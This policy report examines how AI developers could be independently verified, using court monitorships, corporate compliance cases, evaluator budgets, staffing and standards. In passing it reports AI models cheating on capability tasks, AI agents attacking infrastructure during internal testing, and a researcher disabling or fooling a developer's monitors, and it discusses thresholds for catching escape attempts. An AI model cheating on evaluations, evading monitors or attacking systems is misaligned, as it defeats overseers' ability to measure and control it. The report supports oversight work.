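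The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump created in October. Curi reports that the force announced an industry-wide mandate to notify those affected and fix the problem immediately after an incident. The mandate addresses late disclosure, which the White House Accord does not cover, but whether it is legally binding is unclear. Ferguson's two roles also tie the investigation to a White House that has promised not to stifle AI.

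### How a monitorship works

If a case against an AI company ends in a settlement or a guilty plea, the terms may include a court-appointed monitor, who checks that the company reforms. The monitor is usually a lawyer with a team of specialists. The US Department of Justice has used monitors for decades and has published rules for choosing them.

The company usually nominates three candidates for monitor, and prosecutors pick one or ask for more names. The company pays the monitor but can't dismiss them. Under rules from 2023, it also can't hire the monitor for at least three years after the monitorship ends. This reduces the pressure on the monitor to please the company. But monitors depend on other companies to nominate them for later jobs, so a reputation for harshness may still lose them work.

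The monitor next writes a work plan listing the risks to examine, the offices to visit, and the people and records to consult. The company and prosecutors can comment on it. The plan normally stays close to the original offence, so a monitor appointed over misleading claims about test environments might never examine how the company handles dangerous biology, unless the settlement requires it.

Court and regulatory oversight gives much wider access than most voluntary audits. The company must open its documents, staff and premises to review, and prosecutors can treat obstruction as a breach of the settlement. But the company can withhold confidential legal advice, just as Anthropic can withhold it from METR.

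The monitor's first report usually comes within several months and recommends changes. The company must adopt them or propose another way to achieve the same result, and if it can't agree with the monitor, prosecutors decide. Later reports check whether the changes work in practice. The public rarely sees any of these reports, which keeps them from competitors and criminals but also from customers who distrust the company. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court stopped a judge from publishing a monitor's report on money-laundering controls at the bank HSBC.

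At the end of a monitorship, the monitor certifies whether the company's compliance programme is well designed and works, but doesn't guarantee that nobody will break the law again. Most monitorships last about three years. Prosecutors can often extend them by up to a year if the company breaks the terms, or end them early if it no longer needs a monitor. Politics can shorten them too. In 2025 the Justice Department narrowed its use of monitors, and the mining company Glencore announced that the department had ended its monitorships early.

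### Four companies under orders

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users their information was private and then shared it. The order required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years, which Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to carry out. In December 2015 Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data a researcher had collected through a quiz app. The data turned out to cover up to 87 million people. PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 nevertheless found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The public learned the scale of the problem from journalists in March 2018.

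That year, in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" Under FTC Orders*, former FTC lawyer Megan Gray explained how this could happen. The orders called for assessments, which can rest largely on managers' claims about their own controls. An assessor could confirm that Facebook had a procedure for supervising apps without finding out what those apps did with the data.

Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter FTC order. The assessor that reviews its compliance may no longer rely mainly on management's assertions, and the FTC can remove the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg must certify compliance every quarter and risks prosecution if he lies. The company must also report privacy incidents affecting 500 or more users within 30 days. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had again failed to comply fully, citing weaknesses that the new assessor had found. The company, now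 called Meta, disputed this. The new assessor had reported problems at the company that paid it, which the earlier assessments had not done over Cambridge Analytica.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States, paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and accepted Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, as its monitor for three years. The settlement also required Volkswagen to separate the staff who certified cars from those who designed them, and to test cars on the road, so that software could not hide their emissions by recognising a laboratory test.

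Thompson's first annual report under the civil settlement was public, and in it he disagreed with some of Volkswagen's decisions to withhold information on legal and privacy grounds. He certified the compliance programme in 2020. No comparable emissions fraud by Volkswagen in the United States has come to light since, though the company also stopped selling new diesel cars there, which removed much of the opportunity.

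In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the US aviation regulator about the flight software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met terms that included paying over $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. The agreement imposed no monitor, and Boeing reported on its own progress. Two days before the term ended, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight.

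Prosecutors concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had failed to build an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing disputed this but later agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because it gave him too little say over the monitor. In 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Boeing spent more on safety, compensated families and hired a compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November but criticised the agreement for failing to secure accountability.

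Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large US banks, barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its risk management. The bank had to submit plans, carry them out and pay for outside reviews. It at first hoped to satisfy the Federal Reserve within about a year, but the cap lasted until June 2025.

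| Case | What the order required | How long it lasted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | Privacy programme; outside assessment every two years | Meant to last 20 years; replaced after about eight | Assessment missed the Cambridge Analytica problem |
| Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion; stricter assessor; certification by Zuckerberg | 20 years from 2020 | FTC alleged new breaches in 2023; Meta disputed them |
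| Volkswagen, 2017 | Monitor; separate certification staff; road tests | Three years | Monitor certified its programme in 2020 |
| Boeing, 2021 | Compensation and reforms; company reported on itself | Three years | Prosecutors found a breach; a new agreement in 2025 ended the case |
| Wells Fargo, 2018 | No growth until the bank fixed its controls | Over seven years | Federal Reserve lifted the cap in 2025 |

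### Do monitors reduce repeat offending?

*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (2023), by Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy, compared companies that had settled criminal cases with and without a monitor. Having a monitor was associated with 18% to 25% fewer violations, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left. Companies may have behaved better because someone was watching, without changing how they made decisions.

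Comparing companies that had monitors with companies that didn't can't fully separate the effect of a monitor from the reasons for appointing one. Prosecutors tend to impose monitors on companies with weak controls, which are more likely to offend again anyway. That makes monitors look less useful than they are. But such a company may also have paid a large fine, replaced its chief executive and attracted hostile press, any of which could improve its conduct and make the monitor look more useful.

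Counts of recorded violations can also mislead, because a monitor may uncover offences that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Suppose a company commits ten violations a year and investigators detect 30% of them, or three. If a monitor halves the number of violations and doubles the detection rate, investigators still record three (60% of five), and the monitor appears to have had no effect.

### Orders that changed conduct and orders that produced paperwork

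Four companies are too few to prove which features of an order work, but in these cases orders produced more than paperwork where someone gathered evidence that the company had not prepared. Facebook's first assessor could rely on management's description of the controls, whereas Volkswagen's road tests measured actual exhaust emissions. The equivalent for an AI developer would be for an assessor to try to break out of the company's test environment, without warning the staff who run it, rather than read its policy on isolation.

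The order against Wells Fargo also gave the bank a continuing reason to finish its repairs, because the restriction lasted until they were complete. Suppose a restriction costs a company $10 million a year and a real repair costs $40 million. If the restriction lasts until the repair is complete, the repair pays for itself once the company would otherwise expect over four more years of restriction. If the restriction expires after three years regardless, the repair won't end it sooner. Boeing's agreement had an end date and didn't limit its business. Prosecutors could punish a failure only after finding one, and they had left Boeing to report on itself.

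Growth caps also harm people outside the company, because a restricted bank makes fewer loans. In 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed Wells Fargo's cap so that the bank could lend to small businesses during the pandemic. A court could similarly exempt safety research from a limit on an AI developer's training runs, though the developer would then have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

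OpenAI decided for itself when to end its latest training pause, which it announced on 25 September. The complaint says the pause ended six days later, on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire. OpenAI had said it would resume training only with more safeguards in place, and it may have had them. A court order could have required someone else to confirm that before training resumed.

An order also has to cover the activity that went wrong. Boeing's 2021 agreement focused on the company's deception of the regulator, while the 2024 blowout happened on a plane that had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel. An injunction against OpenAI that covered only the models it releases would similarly miss internal tests.

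## What verification costs and who could do it

Finding people who know how to examine an AI company's internal tests is a bigger difficulty than money. A court can order the company to open those tests to outsiders, but it can't supply the expertise. A developer the size of Anthropic could pay for resident evaluators, a staffed hotline and researchers for its board committee with well under 1% of its revenue.

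### What evaluators spend

METR's operating budget for 2025 was about $8.2 million, according to Impala Digital's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page in a grants database that gives no breakdown. METR wrote in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. Both figures understate the cost of the work because METR also uses a significant amount of free computing from AI companies.

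Staff are probably the largest expense. Forethought, a research nonprofit, doesn't evaluate models, but its budget gives a rough cost per person. *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) budgets $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time staff in 2026, or $5.1 million for 16.02. Either way, each person costs about $318,000, including overheads.

At that rate, METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, which took the equivalent of two and a half people from 12 August to 29 October, would have cost about $170,000 in labour. Apollo Research's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years, at a cost of about $640,000. OpenAI supplies their tools and computing, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks would have cost less than $20,000. That researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors "with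 modest effort", according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026).

The computing cost of testing a model depends on how many tokens evaluators let it use. Suppose they set it 100 tasks, let it try each one ten times and pay $10 per million tokens. The tests cost $100,000 at 10 million tokens per attempt and $1 million at 100 million. The UK's AI Security Institute compared those two token budgets and found that the smaller one can understate what a model can do.

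People also have to read the results. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks of about 13 hours, but cut the estimate to about six after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating. Investigating an incident also takes computing power, and METR used about $400,000 of credit to analyze the Hugging Face logs.

An evaluator trusted with a developer's secrets must also protect itself. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key and used about $600,000 of donated computing credits. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it increased its security spending. In February, METR had described its precautions, which include background checks, a list of approved programs and outside security testing at least once a year.

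### What older rules have cost

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of listed US companies to assess their financial controls every year, and requires larger companies to have an outside auditor check those controls. In 2003 the SEC forecast an average cost of $91,000 per company, not counting the auditor's fee. Two years later, Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of about $5 billion. They had spent an average of $4.36 million on compliance in the first year, including about $1.3 million in auditors' fees. The SEC's average included many smaller companies, but the gap is still a reason to distrust early estimates of what AI audit laws will cost.

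A 2009 SEC study found that the average cost for companies that needed the outside check fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after regulators relaxed the rules in 2007.

Smaller companies paid more for audits relative to their revenue. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2006 that companies worth up to $75 million paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for those worth more than $1 billion. In 2025 the GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when companies lost their exemption from the outside check.

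The European Commission made a much lower estimate for its AI Act in 2021. It expected a typical high-risk AI system, costing about €170,000, to need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000 to €7,500 of verification. High-risk systems include software for sorting job applications, so these figures are of little use for estimating the cost of auditing a whole frontier developer.

Hotlines are cheap to set up. In 2018 the European Commission estimated that a medium-sized company would spend €1,374 to start one and €1,055 a year to run it. Seriously investigating even one report would cost more than that.

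Monitors whom companies accept under agreements with prosecutors can cost far more. Zimmer, a maker of artificial joints, had the former US attorney general John Ashcroft as its monitor. In 2007 it said it expected to pay him and his firm between $28 million and $52 million over 18 months. The fee became a scandal, so it is better evidence of how much a monitor can cost than of the usual price.

### A yearly budget for one developer

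The budget below is for a company like Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. It recommends covering at least three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, what its security controls allow those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. The budget assigns two evaluators to each subject in the low case and ten in the high case.

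| Item | Low case | Cost | High case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team | 6 people at $320,000 | $1.9m | 30 people at $1m | $30.0m |
| Computing for tests | 4 rounds at $100,000 | $0.4m | 12 rounds at $1m | $12.0m |
| Computing for incident logs | 1 investigation at $400,000 | $0.4m | 4 investigations at $400,000 | $1.6m |
| Legal work | 2,000 hours at $500 | $1.0m | 10,000 hours at $1,000 | $10.0m |
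| Security | 1 engineer at $320,000; $180,000 for testing | $0.5m | 4 engineers at $1m; $1m for equipment and testing | $5.0m |
| Hotline | $50,000 contract; 85 reports at $5,000 each | $0.5m | $200,000 contract; 255 reports at $20,000 each | $5.3m |
| Staff for the board committee | 3 people at $320,000 | $1.0m | 10 people at $1m | $10.0m |
| Total | | $5.7m | | $73.9m |

The low estimate for staff costs follows Forethought's budget. The high estimate assumes that evaluators have to pay closer to what developers pay. For hotline reports, the low estimate uses NAVEX's median of 1.6 per 100 employees, and the high estimate is three times that. The legal, security and hotline prices are assumptions, so the totals show only the rough scale.

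Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The article's figure for revenue per employee implies total revenue of about $35 billion over the previous 12 months. The high case would cost 0.21% of that and the low case 0.016%. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in the high-case cost in less than ten hours.

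The high budget would have been a larger share of revenue a year earlier. It would have taken 1.6% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was $4.59 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss. Financial Express puts that loss at $567 million, and one quarter's share of the high budget would have increased it by only about 3%.

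Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year each, nearly three times the high case, though safety spending can cover much more than outside checks.

The budget leaves out a monitor imposed by a court or a settlement, which would add $19 million to $35 million a year at Zimmer's rates. It also omits the time employees spend answering evaluators' questions and the cost of delaying a release. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If postponing a new model reduced that by 5%, a week's delay would cost about $65 million, nearly as much as the whole high case. A company may therefore welcome evaluators but resist letting them delay a release.

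### Too few people

Placing 30 resident evaluators at each of five frontier developers would take 150 people. At Forethought's cost per person, METR's 2025 budget would have paid for about 26. METR has hired more people since then, but its small staff also reviews risk reports, builds new tests and investigates incidents. Jacob Krell, who said that six people could not audit a frontier lab, told Global Security Mag that the test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

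Evaluators recruit from the same small pool as the developers they examine. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR needs people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and that the companies' "skyrocketing" pay limits its hiring. METR has also hired from these companies, including an economist from OpenAI. Former employees know which records exist and which questions to ask, but they may own shares or have friends on the team under review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a rule that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Selling shares removes that conflict, but an evaluator may still hope to work at the company later.

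More money would help evaluators compete, but they can't accept it from everyone who offers. Barnes wrote that METR would take gifts from individual lab employees under certain conditions, but METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations from employees of frontier companies. AVERI took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry pay into a common fund for larger numbers of audits. US listed companies already finance the inspection of accountants in a similar way, but AI developers have not yet set up such a fund.

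Larger organisations could also move existing staff into this work. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, in charge. Accenture can supply people faster than a nonprofit can recruit them, but it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which would provide engineers who have dealt with a real attack by AI agents.

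Governments can train evaluators whose careers depend less on the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2025 that it had £66 million a year, has tested models from several developers and hired researchers from them. But a national institute can lose funding or change its priorities after an election, so it can't be the only employer of evaluators.

### Work that needs a security clearance

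Some tests require classified information. To judge whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which details are dangerous, and the US government keeps many of them secret. A high-level clearance requires an official sponsor and, generally, US citizenship, and it often takes most of a year. Many good evaluators at METR or Apollo could not get one quickly, or at all.

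Developers can leave these tests to government specialists. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, since 2024. The specialists have the necessary knowledge, but the public learns little about their methods or results, and a company could quote a favourable conclusion that outsiders cannot check.

Technology might reduce the number of people who need to see secrets. MINT Research describes Carly Tryens's argument, published on AVERI's website, for using a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an auditor can run agreed checks without taking the underlying data away. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this in a small pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute. One side could keep its model private and the other could keep its test questions private. The pilot used a small model, so it does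 not establish that the method would work for a full audit of a frontier model.

### No agreed pass mark

Accountants compare a company's books with published accounting rules. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules for how low the risk of sabotage must be or how often a monitor may miss an agent that breaks out of a test. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic acknowledges there are also no settled terms for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

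METR staff have contributed to two attempts at common standards. STREAM lists what developers should publish to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. These standards can make reports easier to compare, but two evaluators could follow both and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

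For narrow claims, a company and its auditor could agree on a threshold before testing, such as monitors catching at least 99% of attempted escapes. If the auditor staged 300 independent attempts and the monitors caught every one, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the real rate met the threshold. At $100 to $1,000 of computing per attempt, this would cost between $30,000 and $300,000. Agents may find methods the auditor didn't think of, so a pass would apply only to attacks similar to those staged.

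METR's test of Anthropic's monitors came close to this, but METR reported how easily its researcher beat the monitors rather than a score against a published threshold. A regulator could require such thresholds without waiting for experts to agree on an acceptable risk of catastrophe.

### Models that change before the report

Anthropic released three models in September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A two-month audit of any of them would have ended after the company had a newer model to sell. For its first report on risks inside four companies, METR gathered evidence from 16 February to 16 March and published 64 days later, on 19 May. At its September pace, Anthropic could release about six models in those 64 days.

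Testing only the model that a company is about to release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits if companies hire embedded evaluators, but the timing supports its argument, because the agents attacked during internal testing.

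Tests also go out of date. By February 2026, METR's expanded set of tasks was nearly too easy for the best models, according to its *Progress Report December* (2026). By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure. An evaluator therefore has to keep paying for new tests just to measure models as well as its old tests once did.

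METR now considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than a separate review of each model at release. Its two exercises this year examined evidence from periods about six months apart, whereas GovAI wants a report every quarter. Much of a company's monitoring stays in place when it changes models, so evaluators who remain inside the company can examine what is new without starting again. They would still need a rule requiring an immediate review when the company releases a model with unusual new abilities.

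### Rivals who stay closed

A developer may also fear that admitting evaluators when its competitors don't will help those competitors. Suppose admitting evaluators earns a company 10 in trust and loses it 5 in money and delay, with a 40% chance that they publish something damaging. If its rivals publish nothing, customers may assume the rivals are safer, and the damage might be 20. The company then expects to lose 3, since 10 − 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −3. If every developer publishes, customers can see that the others have faults too, so the damage might be only 5, and the company expects to gain 3.

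Competitors might also learn from the report itself, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of the evidence in the November study by METR.

Developers could reduce both problems by accepting the same examination and publishing on the same day. METR tried a version of this when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, but xAI did not take part, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Voluntary matching has also had mixed results. Altman copied Anthropic's pledge within a day, but OpenAI then offered evaluators narrower terms. Illinois will put large developers under a common duty from 2028. A state law may still be hard to enforce against a foreign company that offers its models in the state but has no staff or property in the United States.

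### Antitrust and lawsuits

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Two developers that agree on a common testing method are unlikely to face legal trouble if rivals can use it too. They take a bigger legal risk if they agree to delay releases or boycott an evaluator. A company can ask the US Department of Justice in advance whether it would object to a plan, and Congress could exempt specified safety agreements.

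AI companies have a precedent for sharing information in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the FTC stated in 2014 that companies could generally share information about digital threats without breaking antitrust law. In 2025 an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in AI models. Antitrust concerns have therefore not prevented limited cooperation, but an agreement to slow development would be much harder to justify under antitrust law.

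Evaluators could be sued by a developer for leaking a secret, or by investors or victims over a clean report that turned out to be wrong. A group with METR's budget might not survive one large judgment. Insurance can cover some of this risk, if insurers are willing to sell it. Since 2008, British law has let companies and their auditors agree to limit the auditor's liability, though large companies seldom do. A limit also weakens the auditor's incentive to be careful, so it should not protect one who knowingly issues a false report.

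In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for researchers who test public models without an invitation. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers or close their accounts for good-faith safety work. The Justice Department adopted a related policy for computer security in 2022, telling prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy does not stop companies from suing.

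### Smaller developers and open-weight models

The same budget would be a serious burden for a smaller company. A company at Illinois's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1.1% of that revenue in the low case and nearly 15% in the high case. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 11% even in the low case, although it would have fewer employees, logs and hotline reports to handle. Congress addressed a similar problem in 2010 by permanently exempting the smallest listed companies from the outside check of their financial controls.

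A revenue-based exemption works better for accounting than for AI, because a small developer with generous investors could train a dangerous model before it had many customers. A regulator could instead require every developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to pay for a basic round of tests, and require a full audit only for models that show dangerous abilities. At $100,000, that first round would cost the start-up 0.2% of its revenue. Shared software can lower the price further. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it.

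Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are easier to examine because evaluators don't have to negotiate for access to the weights. METR has tested two of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But an auditor looking for concealment still needs access to the company's records and staff, as with any other model.

An open-weight model has to be audited before release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can still withdraw it or add a filter after a bad audit. The audit of an open-weight model also has to include attempts to retrain it for harmful purposes, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. A clean report would not cover versions that users later alter by removing safeguards or adding tools, and the original developer usually can't see those changes.
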